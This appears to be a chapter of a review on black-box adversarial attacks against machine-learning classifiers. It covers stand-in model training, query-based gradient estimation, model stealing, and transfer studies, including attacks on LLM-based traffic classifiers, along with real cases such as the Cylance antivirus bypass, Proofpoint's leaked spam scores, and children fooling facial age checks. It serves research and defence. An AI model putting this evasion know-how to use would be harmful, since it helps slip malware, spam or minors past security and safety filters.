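An attacker who has little data can use the target to label some. Papernot and colleagues sent about a hundred images to the target and trained a stand-in on the labels it returned. They then used the stand-in's gradient to make a new version of each image, shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that most affected the stand-in's score for the target's label. They sent the new versions to the target for labeling and trained the stand-in again. Each round doubled the collection, so 100 images became 6,400 after six rounds. Queries made of random noise did not produce a usable stand-in.

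The researchers first tried this on MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for customers and returned only labels. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits, and MetaMind trained a model that classified 95% of digits correctly but kept its design secret. One stand-in, started from 150 real digits, reached an accuracy of 81.2%. Another, started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop's trackpad, reached 67.0%. Adversarial examples computed on the two stand-ins fooled MetaMind's model 84.2% and 78.7% of the time, respectively, with changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel's brightness. The attack therefore needed almost none of the original data, and the stand-in didn't have to recognise digits very accurately.

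Amazon and Google also trained digit classifiers for customers. After 800 queries, the attack fooled Amazon's classifier 96.2% of the time and Google's 88.9%. With 2,000 better-chosen queries, it fooled Google's 97.7% of the time. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) also attacked classifiers on both services, and measured how often adversarial examples made for one type of model, such as a neural network, fooled another type, such as a decision tree.

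These results showed that keeping a model on a remote server is not enough to protect it. But digits are an easy case, and a change of 0.3 is large enough to see. The researchers had also supplied the targets' training data, so they were attacking models trained on rented services rather than a product that a company had built to resist attack. Dong and colleagues considered the method impractical for large photograph classifiers because it would need a very large number of queries.

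An attacker can also use a stand-in to get around a defence that makes the target's gradient misleading but leaves the target vulnerable. Papernot and colleagues tested such a defence by training a digit classifier on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.15 and then attacking it with changes of up to 0.3. A one-step attack using the target's own gradient succeeded 10.1% of the time, but the same attack computed on a stand-in succeeded 38.5%. After they trained the classifier on changes of up to 0.3, both attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time.

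### Estimating the gradient from the answers

Some query attacks use no stand-in. The obvious way to find the target's gradient is to change one pixel value at a time and measure how the score changes. For a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, raising and lowering each value takes 536,406 queries, and the attacker needs a new gradient after each step of the attack.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. Their method draws a random pattern u, sends the target one copy of the image with a little of the pattern added and one with the same amount subtracted, and compares the scores for the label the attacker wants:

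gradient ≈ average over u of [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] · u / 2σ

Here P is the score and σ (sigma) sets the strength of the pattern. If adding a pattern raises the score from 0.20 to 0.23 and subtracting it lowers the score to 0.18, the pattern points in a useful direction, so it gets a positive weight in the average. A few dozen queries give a rough gradient, which is enough for projected gradient descent.

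If the target returns only its top label and that label's score, the attacker starts from an image that already gets the wanted label, because the target's answer for the original image wouldn't include that label. They then gradually blend in the original, adjusting the image as they go to keep the label the same. If the target returns only the label, the attacker sends many slightly altered copies of the current image and uses the share that still get the wanted label in place of the score.

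The researchers tested each version on a photograph classifier with random target labels and a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the target returns | Success | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

One commercial image filter at the time charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, the three attacks would cost about $28, $119 and $6,480 per image. Later attacks, such as the most efficient one Debenedetti and colleagues tested, needed far fewer queries, though under different rules.

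The researchers also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that were not probabilities. They made it label a photograph of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%, using a budget of 0.1. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) later estimated that this image took about 20,000 queries. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai, another commercial classifier, that computed adversarial examples on several stand-ins without sending any queries. Only 18% of those examples transferred when the attacker wanted a specific kind of wrong answer.

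Queries therefore make success more reliable, but the attacker has to send new ones for every image. Training a stand-in requires queries only once, and the attacker can then compute any number of adversarial examples in private. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combines the two methods by computing the example on a group of stand-ins and using a few queries to the target to guide the search. With ten stand-ins, the attack made one target assign the chosen label to 98% of images, and success generally rose as the group grew from four to twenty.

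### How well attackers can copy a model today

Training a model on another model's answers, usually called model stealing, has become a research field. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found 97 papers that present methods for copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. Researchers have also copied text classifiers, recommendation systems and, in one case, the spam-scoring model of Proofpoint, a commercial email filter.

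Researchers judge a copy in three ways. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the copy labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, even when the target is wrong. Transferability is the share of adversarial examples computed on the copy that also fool the target. Someone who wants to sell a rival service needs accuracy, but an attacker who wants to get past a filter needs transferability, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee. In Papernot and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, attacks computed on a copy with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those computed on copies with 71%.

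Copying the target model is easier when it returns more information. Besides labels or scores, some services return a map, calculated from the target's gradients, of the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. Some copying methods use only artificially generated queries. The attacker may also start from a pretrained network, a possible advantage that Oliynyk and colleagues say earlier research overlooked.

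Published results don't show how many queries an attacker would need to copy a typical commercial classifier. Only a few of the papers surveyed by Oliynyk and colleagues state what they assume the attacker knows, and only a small fraction of the attacks are similar enough to compare. A quarter of the possible combinations of knowledge and target had been studied only once or twice, and several had never been studied. The survey also left out papers that measure only transferability, so it doesn't show which kind of copy is best for computing adversarial examples.

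## How much it helps to know the training data, the architecture or the defence

An attacker who relies on a stand-in model and never queries the target has to guess the target's training data, its architecture, and whether its builders hardened it against attack. Some wrong guesses weaken the attack far more than others. Researchers measure the effect by matching the stand-in to the target in some respects and not in others.

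### The same training images

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied how many training images and classes the attacker shared with the target. They used four standard image collections, from small greyscale pictures of clothes to 84-by-84-pixel colour photographs. For each test they trained a stand-in and a target with the same architecture, each on half of the available images. The halves were different for no overlap and identical for full overlap, so the amount of training data stayed constant. They then ran projected gradient descent on the stand-in with a budget of 0.3, and measured how much the altered images lowered the target's accuracy on the classes both models were trained on.

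They expected success to rise with both kinds of overlap. The table shows the correlations they found. A correlation of 1 would mean that success always rises as overlap increases, and −1 that it always falls.

| Image collection | Success and shared images | Success and shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

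CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar small photographs, but when the models shared training images, attacks succeeded less often on CIFAR-10 and more often on CIFAR-100. Richards and colleagues could not explain the difference. They repeated most tests five times. On the two collections with 100 classes, results varied more between runs when the models shared fewer classes. An attacker with a single attempt would therefore find it hard to predict the outcome, even if the average success rate was high.

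Both halves came from the same collection even when they did not overlap, so the experiment measures how much it helps to have the same files rather than just the right kind of data. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, a separate sample from the same collection should often be enough. The CIFAR-10 result fits that view, but the CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet results suggest that having the same files can still help.

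A different problem arises when the stand-in and the target have different classes. If the stand-in distinguishes beagles from bloodhounds, the easiest way to make it misclassify a beagle is to change the photograph so that the stand-in labels it "bloodhound". That change may have no effect on a target without a bloodhound class. Richards and colleagues designed a masked attack to avoid this. At each step, it hides a random selection of the stand-in's classes and computes a change to the photograph. It does this for 100 different selections and averages the results, so that a change that depends on one particular class has little influence.

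With the masked attack, the number of classes shared by the attacker's model and the target made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, but success rose steadily with the share of training images they had in common. The main benefit is that the attacker can forecast the result by training two models on separate images with few classes in common, making adversarial examples on the first and testing them on the second. The success rate is a rough lower limit for the real target, but only if the target resembles the second model in other ways, such as its architecture.

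The study used small images and a large budget. The researchers also tried full-sized ImageNet photographs, but only once for each setting and with at most a tenth of the classes shared. They estimated that a complete version with repeated runs would take about 40,000 GPU-hours.

### A different data source or architecture

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* distinguishes eight cases, according to whether the stand-in model matches the target in data source, architecture and class balance. To compare them, the researchers built three two-class tasks: bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. They collected one set of images for each task from Bing and another from Google, so an attacker's images could show the same subjects as the target's but come from a different source. They trained 72 models, using three architectures and four class balances ranging from 50/50 to 20/80, and ran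 almost 13,000 tests.

Architecture made the clearest difference. Attacks did better in all four cases where the architectures matched, including the two where the data came from the other search engine. When the architectures differed, most attacks largely failed, even with data from the same source. Using a different data source also reduced success, but less consistently. The study describes its networks as models for fine-tuning, so a stand-in with the same architecture probably started from the same public pretrained weights as the target. Some of the apparent benefit of knowing the architecture may therefore come from the shared weights.

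The researchers also tried six simple edits that need no model, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. They compared each edit with each computed attack in every case, which gave 336 comparisons per task. The simple edits did better in 79 to 101 of these, depending on the task, mostly where the architectures differed. An attacker who guesses the architecture wrongly may therefore gain little from computing a gradient. But all the attacks were allowed to make large, visible changes, which favours simple edits.

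Class balance mattered most for the direction of the attack. When the target model was trained on four times as many women as men, the attack easily made it label men as women, but rarely the reverse. A model trained mostly on one class probably tends to choose that class when the evidence is weak. This could help attackers evade security filters, because malware and abusive posts are usually the rarer class and attackers want them labelled as the common one.

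*Defense That Attacks* isolates the effect of architecture better, because all its models were trained on ImageNet. A large DenseNet classified only 8.5% of images correctly after an attack computed on a small DenseNet, compared with 15.1% to 34.3% when the attack was computed on a model from one of three other families. But the family name is only a rough guide to how well an attack transfers. MobileNetV3's accuracy was 5.4% after an attack computed on an EfficientNet and 21.3% after one computed on the older MobileNetV2. MobileNetV3 takes parts of its design from EfficientNet, so transfer seems to depend on how similarly two networks process an image.

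### Detectors of fake images

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the scheme to five detectors of manipulated faces. They trained all five on the public collection FaceForensics++, then attacked images from that collection and a second one, Celeb-DF-V2, with changes of up to 9 brightness levels out of 255. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

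| Attack | Same detector, first collection | Another detector, first collection | Same detector, second collection | Another detector, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.6 | 89.8 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| One-step gradient sign | 71.7 | 56.5 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| FPBA, designed for fake-image detectors | 85.8 | 59.9 | 45.5 | 51.5 |

On the first collection, not knowing the architecture lowered the attacker's success rate by 10 to 26 percentage points. The drop was much smaller than in the tests with search-engine images, and the strongest attack still succeeded nine times out of ten.

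The last two columns don't support Serrano and colleagues' conclusion that attackers don't need access to the defender's kind of data. The stand-ins and targets had all learned from the first collection, and only the attacked images came from the second. In the third column the attacker had the target model, so the fall from 99.6% to 65.1% can't come from a lack of knowledge. It shows that the attacks and detectors behave differently on unfamiliar images. Even before any attack, the detectors were worse at telling real faces from fake ones in the second collection. To measure how much the training data helps an attacker, the researchers would have had to train the stand-ins on one collection and the targets on the other.

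Their test of adversarial training has the same limitation. It followed the method of *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), which extends the scheme to adversarially trained models. Training on examples from all three attacks and all five detectors cut the average success of attacks computed on another detector from 68.7% to 6.2%, but on the second collection it rose from 55.8% to 57.0%.

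Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, did change the training data. They studied three detectors for pictures made by diffusion models, a common type of image generator. Each detector runs a picture through all or part of a generator and measures how much the result differs from the original, because a generator usually reproduces generated pictures more closely than real photographs. They trained versions of the detectors for four generators and attacked them with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255.

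When the attacker had full knowledge of the target detector, the attack reduced every detector's accuracy to nearly zero. The attack usually still worked when the attacker's substitute model was trained on images from a different generator or used a different detection method. When both differed, the targets' average accuracy was between 49% and 52%.

Jiang and colleagues found that the detectors scored 50% because they tended to put every picture in one class, rather than guessing at random, and half of the test pictures were real and half generated. An attacker who wants a generated picture to pass as real therefore succeeds only if that class is "real". Without knowledge of the data or the method, the attacker could make the detector useless but couldn't choose which answer it would give. The attacker still had some relevant knowledge, because all three methods measure reconstruction error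 and so share a weakness. A detector that works on another principle might be harder to attack this way.

### Public data without the architecture

In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) gave the attacker the public training data but no knowledge of the target's architecture. The classifiers were meant to recognise attacks in records of network traffic. The attacker's stand-in for the target combined many decision trees. The targets were LightGBM (a similar tree-based model), a small neural network, and seven large language models that read a written description of each connection. The attack changed only features that a sender controls directly, such as the number of bytes sent, and not features such as the size of the reply.

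The table shows the percentage of correctly classified connections that each kind of target misclassified after the gradient-based attack, averaged over five budgets.

| Dataset | LightGBM | Neural network | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 32.0 | 0.9 | 28.6 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 32.7 | 6.4 | 29.3 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 47.8 | 22.2 | 69.1 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 44.1 | 3.9 | 30.8 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 7.5 | 1.4 | 54.0 |

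Knowing the training data therefore didn't guarantee success, since the same altered records fooled the tree-based target between two and 35 times as often as the neural network. Which attack worked best also depended on how closely the stand-in matched the target. On CIC-IDS-2018, the stand-in and LightGBM gave the same answer for 98% of connections, and an attack that changed one feature at a time succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 48% for the gradient-based attack. Against the language models, which agreed with the stand-in much less, the one-feature attack did worse on every dataset. This fits the overfitting to the stand-in that Dong and colleagues described.

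The language models' results are harder to attribute to shared data, because Li did not fine-tune four of the seven on the traffic records. In one check on RT-IoT2022, the computed attack made a language model misclassify 60.7% of connections, compared with 45.2% for random changes of the same size. When Li presented the same values in another text format, random changes were at least as effective as computed ones. In a smaller comparison, attacks using stand-ins based on trees, a neural network and a simple weighted sum all had average success rates of about 50%. Much of the misclassification may therefore come from the language models' sensitivity to any change in the numbers.

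These figures also overstate what a real intruder could do. Li altered the recorded features without producing traffic, so some changes might be impossible or might stop the intrusion from working. The largest budget allowed a feature to change by up to half its range. The success rates also include harmless connections that a target labelled as attacks, and attacks that it mistook for another kind but would still have flagged.

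### Whether the target has a defence

Most tests of transfer to a defended target use an undefended stand-in. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) asked whether a defended stand-in would work better. They tested nine attacks across 181 public image classifiers, using 18 as stand-ins and the rest as targets. The defended models came from the public ranking RobustBench. The perturbation budget was 8 levels out of 255 for the small CIFAR-10 photographs and 4 for ImageNet.

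The table shows the average percentage of images that the targets misclassified. The defended stand-in is the one with middling robustness in each collection.

| Stand-in | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Undefended | 77.4 | 14.8 | 57.4 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 26.8 | 21.3 | 32.4 | 32.6 |

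On average, attackers did better when their stand-in and the target were both defended or both undefended. Fenaux and colleagues also compared ten defended stand-ins, from the weakest to the strongest, and found no consistent link between a stand-in's robustness and the success of attacks computed on it.

They conclude that the usual tests, which use undefended stand-ins, understate the danger to defended models by a factor of up to 3.73. With undefended stand-ins, the best attack raised the defended CIFAR-10 models' error rate by 4.61 percentage points. With a defended stand-in, the best attack raised it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. For ImageNet the factor was 2.15. The CIFAR-10 factor is high partly because the 4.61-point increase is so small, and the defended models still classified 70.5% of images correctly under the stronger attack. The correction applies only to defended targets,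 because undefended stand-ins are already the better choice for attacking undefended ones.

*Defense That Attacks* reports the same weakness in adversarially trained models. It compares four small architectures as stand-ins, each with and without adversarial training. Adversarially trained targets classified 48.1% of images correctly when the stand-in was an ordinary model, but 13.2% when the stand-in was also adversarially trained.

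The two studies disagree about which stand-ins work better against ordinary targets. In *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained stand-ins were also more effective against these targets, reducing their accuracy to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary stand-ins. Fenaux and colleagues found ordinary stand-ins far more effective. The difference may come from the budgets, which limit the size of the changes used in training and in the attack. *Defense That Attacks* trained its models to resist changes of 2 levels out of 255 and attacked them with changes of 16. Its stand-ins were therefore only lightly hardened, and its adversarially trained targets faced changes eight times as large as those they had trained on. Neither study varied the training budget separately, so this explanation is untested.

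Richards and colleagues also found that adversarial training could make the target more vulnerable when the attack budget was large. When they trained both the stand-in and the target this way on Mini-ImageNet, the target was up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than when both were trained normally. The loss was smallest when the two models shared all their classes and images, as they do in the usual tests of adversarial training.

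### What an operator gains by hiding the defence

If attackers benefit from matching the target, an operator might gain by not revealing whether it has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues estimated that gain with game theory. The operator chooses a defended or undefended model, and the attacker chooses a defended or undefended stand-in. The attacker wants as many errors as possible and the operator as few as possible. For one momentum-based attack on ImageNet, the error rates in per cent are:

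| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended stand-in | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended stand-in | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Suppose first that the operator announces whether the model is defended, and the attacker then picks the matching stand-in. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player sees the other's move before choosing. The error rate would be 58.16% for an undefended model and 36.41% for a defended one, so the operator chooses the defended model.

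Now suppose that both sides choose without seeing the other's move, as in a Nash game. The operator can pick at random, using an undefended model with probability q. The best q is the one that makes both stand-ins equally good for the attacker, since with any other value the attacker could gain by choosing the better stand-in:

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy saves the operator 0.34 percentage points.

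Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both image collections. The operator lost nothing by being open in seven of the 18 cases and lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points in the others. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. The researchers take this as evidence that transparency can conflict with security, but the losses they measured are very small.

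The saving also depends on the operator sometimes using an undefended model. An operator who always uses a defended one gains nothing from secrecy if the attacker expects that. Every input in the game is an attack, whereas a real operator handles mostly ordinary inputs and would also weigh clean accuracy, which on ImageNet averaged 75.8% for undefended models and 71.7% for defended ones. The game doesn't cover other secrets, such as which defence the operator uses or how it works.

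Secrecy about a defence can matter more when the attacker misjudges how often operators use one. In this example, the attacker loses 6.4 points by using an undefended stand-in against a defended target, and 23.3 points by wrongly expecting a defence. The undefended stand-in is therefore the better choice whenever the attacker thinks the target has more than a 21.5% chance of being undefended. An attacker who believes that few products have such defences has good reason to start with one.

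### Who has the training data

Fenaux and colleagues consider attacks through a stand-in model the most realistic kind, because the attacker needs only the training data, which they say typically comes from public sources. Richards and colleagues think attackers seldom have the target's data and are likely to know more about its architecture, because companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely share their labelled examples.

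The first view fits classifiers trained on standard public datasets, including many research models for photographs, deepfakes and network traffic, and some products whose builders had no better data. It partly fits a product built on a public pretrained network, even if the company keeps its own training data secret.

The second view suits systems whose operators collect and label their own data. Richards and colleagues give malware detection, biometric recognition and medicine as examples. A hospital might use a classifier to judge pain from patients' faces, and someone seeking drugs might want to fool it. The attacker couldn't send it test images and would have to take their own photographs of faces. They probably wouldn't know the hospital's categories either, since medicine has many ways of classifying pain. Makers of antivirus software also divide malware into different families and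 keep changing them. Spam filters that learn from users' reports belong in this group too.

An attacker targeting one of these private systems needs to know how well data they collect themselves can replace the operator's. The comparison of Bing and Google images comes closest to an answer, but both collections were gathered and cleaned by the same procedure. An attacker's collection would probably differ more from a company's private records than those two collections did from each other, so the attack's success rate could fall further than it did in that experiment.

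## What has happened to products in use

A company can keep its training data private and still reveal much of what its classifier learned from it. In 2019, researchers found weaknesses in two commercial security products without seeing their training data. They had a copy of one product's model on their own computer, and they collected scores that the other product wrote into emails. More recently, many websites have begun to estimate visitors' ages from a picture of the face, and children have a reason to try to fool these checks.

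### Cylance: text from a computer game

Cylance, a subsidiary of BlackBerry, sold CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to recognise malware. The network ran on the customer's computer and gave each program a score from −1000 (most malicious) to 1000 (most harmless). *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, found a way past the network.

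Skylight's researchers began with the product's log, which recorded the score of each file it examined. They then found the model among the installed files. Cylance had encrypted the model, but the researchers wrote a small program that ran the product's scoring code, so they could score any file in private as often as they liked. Patents and public talks helped them understand how the code worked.

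The product described each program with 7,000 features, which the network combined into a single score. Another mechanism then compared the program with a few dozen known families of software. If the program was close enough to one of them, the product treated it as harmless or malicious whatever its score. The researchers took this mechanism to be a list of exceptions that Cylance had added to correct the network's mistakes.

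Disguising malware as one of the exceptions seemed hopeless, because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. But many of the network's features depended only on which pieces of text a program contained, and text is easy to add. It was hard to know which text to add, because the model stored only coded fingerprints of the text it checked for.

One entry in the list of exceptions had the name of a popular online game, so the researchers guessed that Cylance had first made an exception for the game and later retrained the network to classify it correctly. If so, the network might have learned to treat the game's text as a sign of a harmless program. They bought the game and added its text to a copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, which raised the tool's score from −852 to 999.

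This attack is much like adding innocent words to spam. The game's text had probably been a good sign of a harmless program in the training data, but anyone could copy it into a malicious one. The researchers never saw that data, so their explanation of how the bias arose is a guess, though it led them to text that fooled the classifier.

Several success rates have appeared in public:

| Where the figure comes from | Success rate | What it covers |
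|---|---|---|
| Skylight, first reports | over 83% | 384 malicious files |
| Skylight, full account | 88.54% | 384 malicious files, with the text added several times |
| CERT Coordination Center | about 85% | "malicious files tested" |
| Cylance | 50% | the company's internal tests |

The first figure comes from SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. Skylight's 88.54% is 340 of the 384 files. Skylight describes repeated additions as an improvement, so the lower figure is probably for adding the text once. The third and fourth figures come from *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws. The 85% in the notice looks like Skylight's result rounded, not the result of a new test. The notice doesn't include which files Cylance used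 or how it ran its tests, so the 50% may reflect harder files, a more complete version of the product, or both.

The difference between the two success rates matters little to an attacker who owns a copy of the product, because they can test each altered file before using it. At a 50% success rate, they would need two files, on average, to get one that passes. The CERT Coordination Center also judged that the effort would be low at either rate.

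Cylance disputed how serious the problem was. In its first statement, BlackBerry (2019) confirmed an issue that attackers could use to bypass "the anti-malware component of the product". On 21 July, three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry (2019) said the technique was not a universal bypass but got past "one of the anti-malware components" in certain circumstances.

"Universal" was an exaggeration, since 44 of Skylight's 384 files failed to pass as harmless even with repeated additions. But Skylight had also run altered hacking tools and malware on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped them. This is evidence that the remaining components would not have caught the files, at least for the programs Skylight tried.

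Cylance's fix removed the features that were easiest to tamper with, changed the code that reads files to detect manipulation, and changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop attacks that used Skylight's text, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left room for similar attacks. It based that prediction on experience with image and face recognition, and knew of no public evidence about whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder.

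SecurityWeek reports that Skylight published its findings without giving Cylance a chance to prepare a fix. Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had "fully remediated" the flaw by the end of July. In September, BlackBerry announced in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) that SE Labs, an independent testing company, had examined the latest version at BlackBerry's request. The next day, Skylight wrote that its method still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight had been unable to check.

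### Proofpoint: scores in the email headers

Proofpoint sells a filter that organisations use to screen incoming email. *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, covers versions of the filter up to September 2019. According to the entry, an outsider could collect the filter's scores from email headers, the technical lines that accompany a message, and use them to train a copy of the scoring model. They could then study the copy to learn what kind of email scores well.

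The filter added these scores mainly so that customers could see how it had judged each message. An outsider could see them by writing to an address that didn't exist, because if the filter passed the message on, the customer's mail server might return it with the scores included. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) advises customers to have the filter check that recipients exist, and says they can also stop adding the scores without making the product less effective.

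A numerical score is much more useful to an attacker than the signals available to earlier spammers. Graham-Cumming's attack in 2004 revealed only whether a message had arrived. Suppose a filter blocks messages scoring above 50 and the sender can see the scores. If changing one sentence lowers a message's score from 90 to 84, the filter still blocks it, but the sender knows that the change helped and by how much. With enough scored messages, the sender can train a substitute model and test further changes on it without using the real filter.

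Proofpoint argued that the practical danger was small. It updates its spam rules every five minutes, and the vast majority of its customers also use a newer engine that adjusts in real time for each recipient. A copy trained on a batch of collected scores would not match that engine. The exposed score was also an interim value that the product doesn't use directly to block spam, and it came from the part of the product that detects spam, not viruses or other malware.

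These are good reasons to expect attacks to succeed less often against the whole product than against the copied model. But frequent updates help less if the filter keeps penalising the same phrases, because a spammer can still use an old copy to find out which phrases to avoid. The interim score could also be a useful guide if it usually correlates with the final decision. Neither Proofpoint nor MITRE reports how often emails designed with the copy got past the full product.

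Both give the flaw a severity of 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. The standard formula behind this number rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. Here the exposed scores count as a small loss of confidentiality, with no loss of the other two. The rating therefore measures the leak itself and reflects little of the harm from any spam that the leak helps to deliver.

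### Facial age checks

A facial age estimator estimates a person's age from a picture of their face, and the website compares the estimate with a threshold. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, platforms that host pornography and some other harmful content must now use "highly effective" age checks, and the regulator Ofcom accepts facial age estimation as one method. Instagram, PlayStation and OnlyFans have used it. A platform that fails to comply can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

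Facial age estimates are imprecise even when nobody is trying to deceive the system. POST cites an average error of about 2.5 years for the best systems around the ages of 16 to 18. Services therefore often set a "challenge age" above the legal limit. For example, a site for over-18s may accept the face check alone only from people who look at least 25.

Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, tested how simple changes in appearance affect age estimates. They used an AI image editor to add a beard, grey hair, make-up or wrinkles to 329 photographs of people aged 10 to 21 from public research collections. They then gave the original and edited pictures to five specialised age estimators and three general models that can answer questions about images.

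In the table, the flip rate is the share of faces that a model judged to be under 18 before the edit and 18 or over after it.

| Edit | Average change in estimated age | Average flip rate | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | +3.6 years | 47% | 28–69% |
| Grey hair | +2.1 years | 23% | 13–33% |
| Make-up | 0.0 years | 37% | 29–49% |
| Wrinkles | +1.5 years | 27% | 19–34% |
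| All four | +7.7 years | 69% | 59–83% |

The specialised estimators were more sensitive to beards, and the general models were more sensitive to grey hair. Children aged 10 to 12 rarely crossed the threshold with a single edit, because the models had estimated their ages as well below 18 before the edit. Teenagers aged 15 to 17 crossed it most often.

The make-up result shows why flip rates need careful interpretation. Make-up left the average estimate unchanged, yet more than a third of the faces flipped. Shen and colleagues explain that it raised some estimates that were already close to 18. But an edit that raised some estimates and lowered others would also push some past 18, so the flip rate doesn't show that make-up generally raises these models' age estimates. The rates also include some people aged 18 to 21 whom a model had wrongly classified as minors and correctly classified as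 adults after the edit.

A challenge age of 25 would have stopped many of the flips that Shen and colleagues counted, because they set the threshold at exactly 18. After all four edits, a model that had correctly estimated a 16-year-old's age would estimate about 24 on average, still below 25. Most of the faces that specialised models flipped because of a beard received estimates between 19 and 28, so only some would have passed the stricter threshold.

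The pictures were also edited images, not photographs of teenagers in costume. The researchers asked the editor to add a realistic full beard with a little grey and the wrinkles of someone aged 35 to 50, which may be more convincing than what a teenager could do with shop-bought materials. But the editor refused more often to alter pictures of real minors, so the true rates could be higher. The study used single still images and didn't test complete age-check systems, which may ask for a video or use other information.

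### Drawn stubble and the training data

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, used cruder changes and a threshold of 13, the usual minimum age for social media. They used a simple graphics program to draw stubble, a moustache, eye make-up or lipstick onto pictures of children, so that the additions looked like marker pen or ordinary cosmetics. They tested seven models on three collections of faces. For comparison, they made photorealistic versions with an image generator.

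Here the flip rate is the share of children whom a model correctly judged to be under 13 before the change but not after it.

| Change | Drawn, average | Drawn, highest for any model and collection | Photorealistic, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubble or beard | 20.8% | 61.4% | 36.3% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 39.5% | 8.8% |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% | 22.4% | 9.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 8.4% | 15.7% |

A trick that fools one age estimator may fail on another. Drawn stubble made MiVOLO, a specialised age estimator, switch its classification from child to adult for between 42.5% and 61.4% of the children, depending on the collection. For LLaVA-1.6, a general model that answers questions about images, the figure was never above 7.3%. A drawn moustache made MiVOLO slightly better at recognising children on all three collections.

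Sarridis and colleagues attribute the weakness to patterns in the training data. In ordinary photographs, people with facial hair are nearly always adults, so a model that relies on facial hair will usually be right. This resembles Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features, except that this pattern is visible and people use it too. The pattern is fragile because a child can draw on facial hair in a minute. The researchers did not examine the models' training sets directly, but a retraining experiment fits their explanation. They kept MiVOLO's internal features fixed and trained a small new classifier on top, with drawn-on versions making up only about 1% of the under-age pictures. A training method designed to counter misleading patterns cut the flip rate for stubble from 34.3% to 3.7%, so the features must already have contained enough information to tell most children with drawn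 stubble from adults. The test used the same four drawings as the training, so it doesn't show how well the new classifier would work against a different disguise.

The errors were more common for some groups of children than for others. Averaged over the seven models on one collection, drawn stubble flipped the result for 24.0% of Indian children and 13.9% of East Asian children. Girls had higher flip rates than boys for every change, with the largest gaps for lipstick (10.2% against 7.8%) and eye make-up (4.8% against 2.4%). An average flip rate can therefore understate how often a check fails for some groups.

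### Do these tricks work on real age checks?

At least one attempt to fool a product in use seems to have worked. Euronews (2026) reports that a British mother caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil to pass a platform's age check, which then verified him as 15. The mother was speaking to researchers for Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act*, which also includes a survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. Of the children, 46% thought age checks were easy to bypass and 17% thought they were difficult to bypass.

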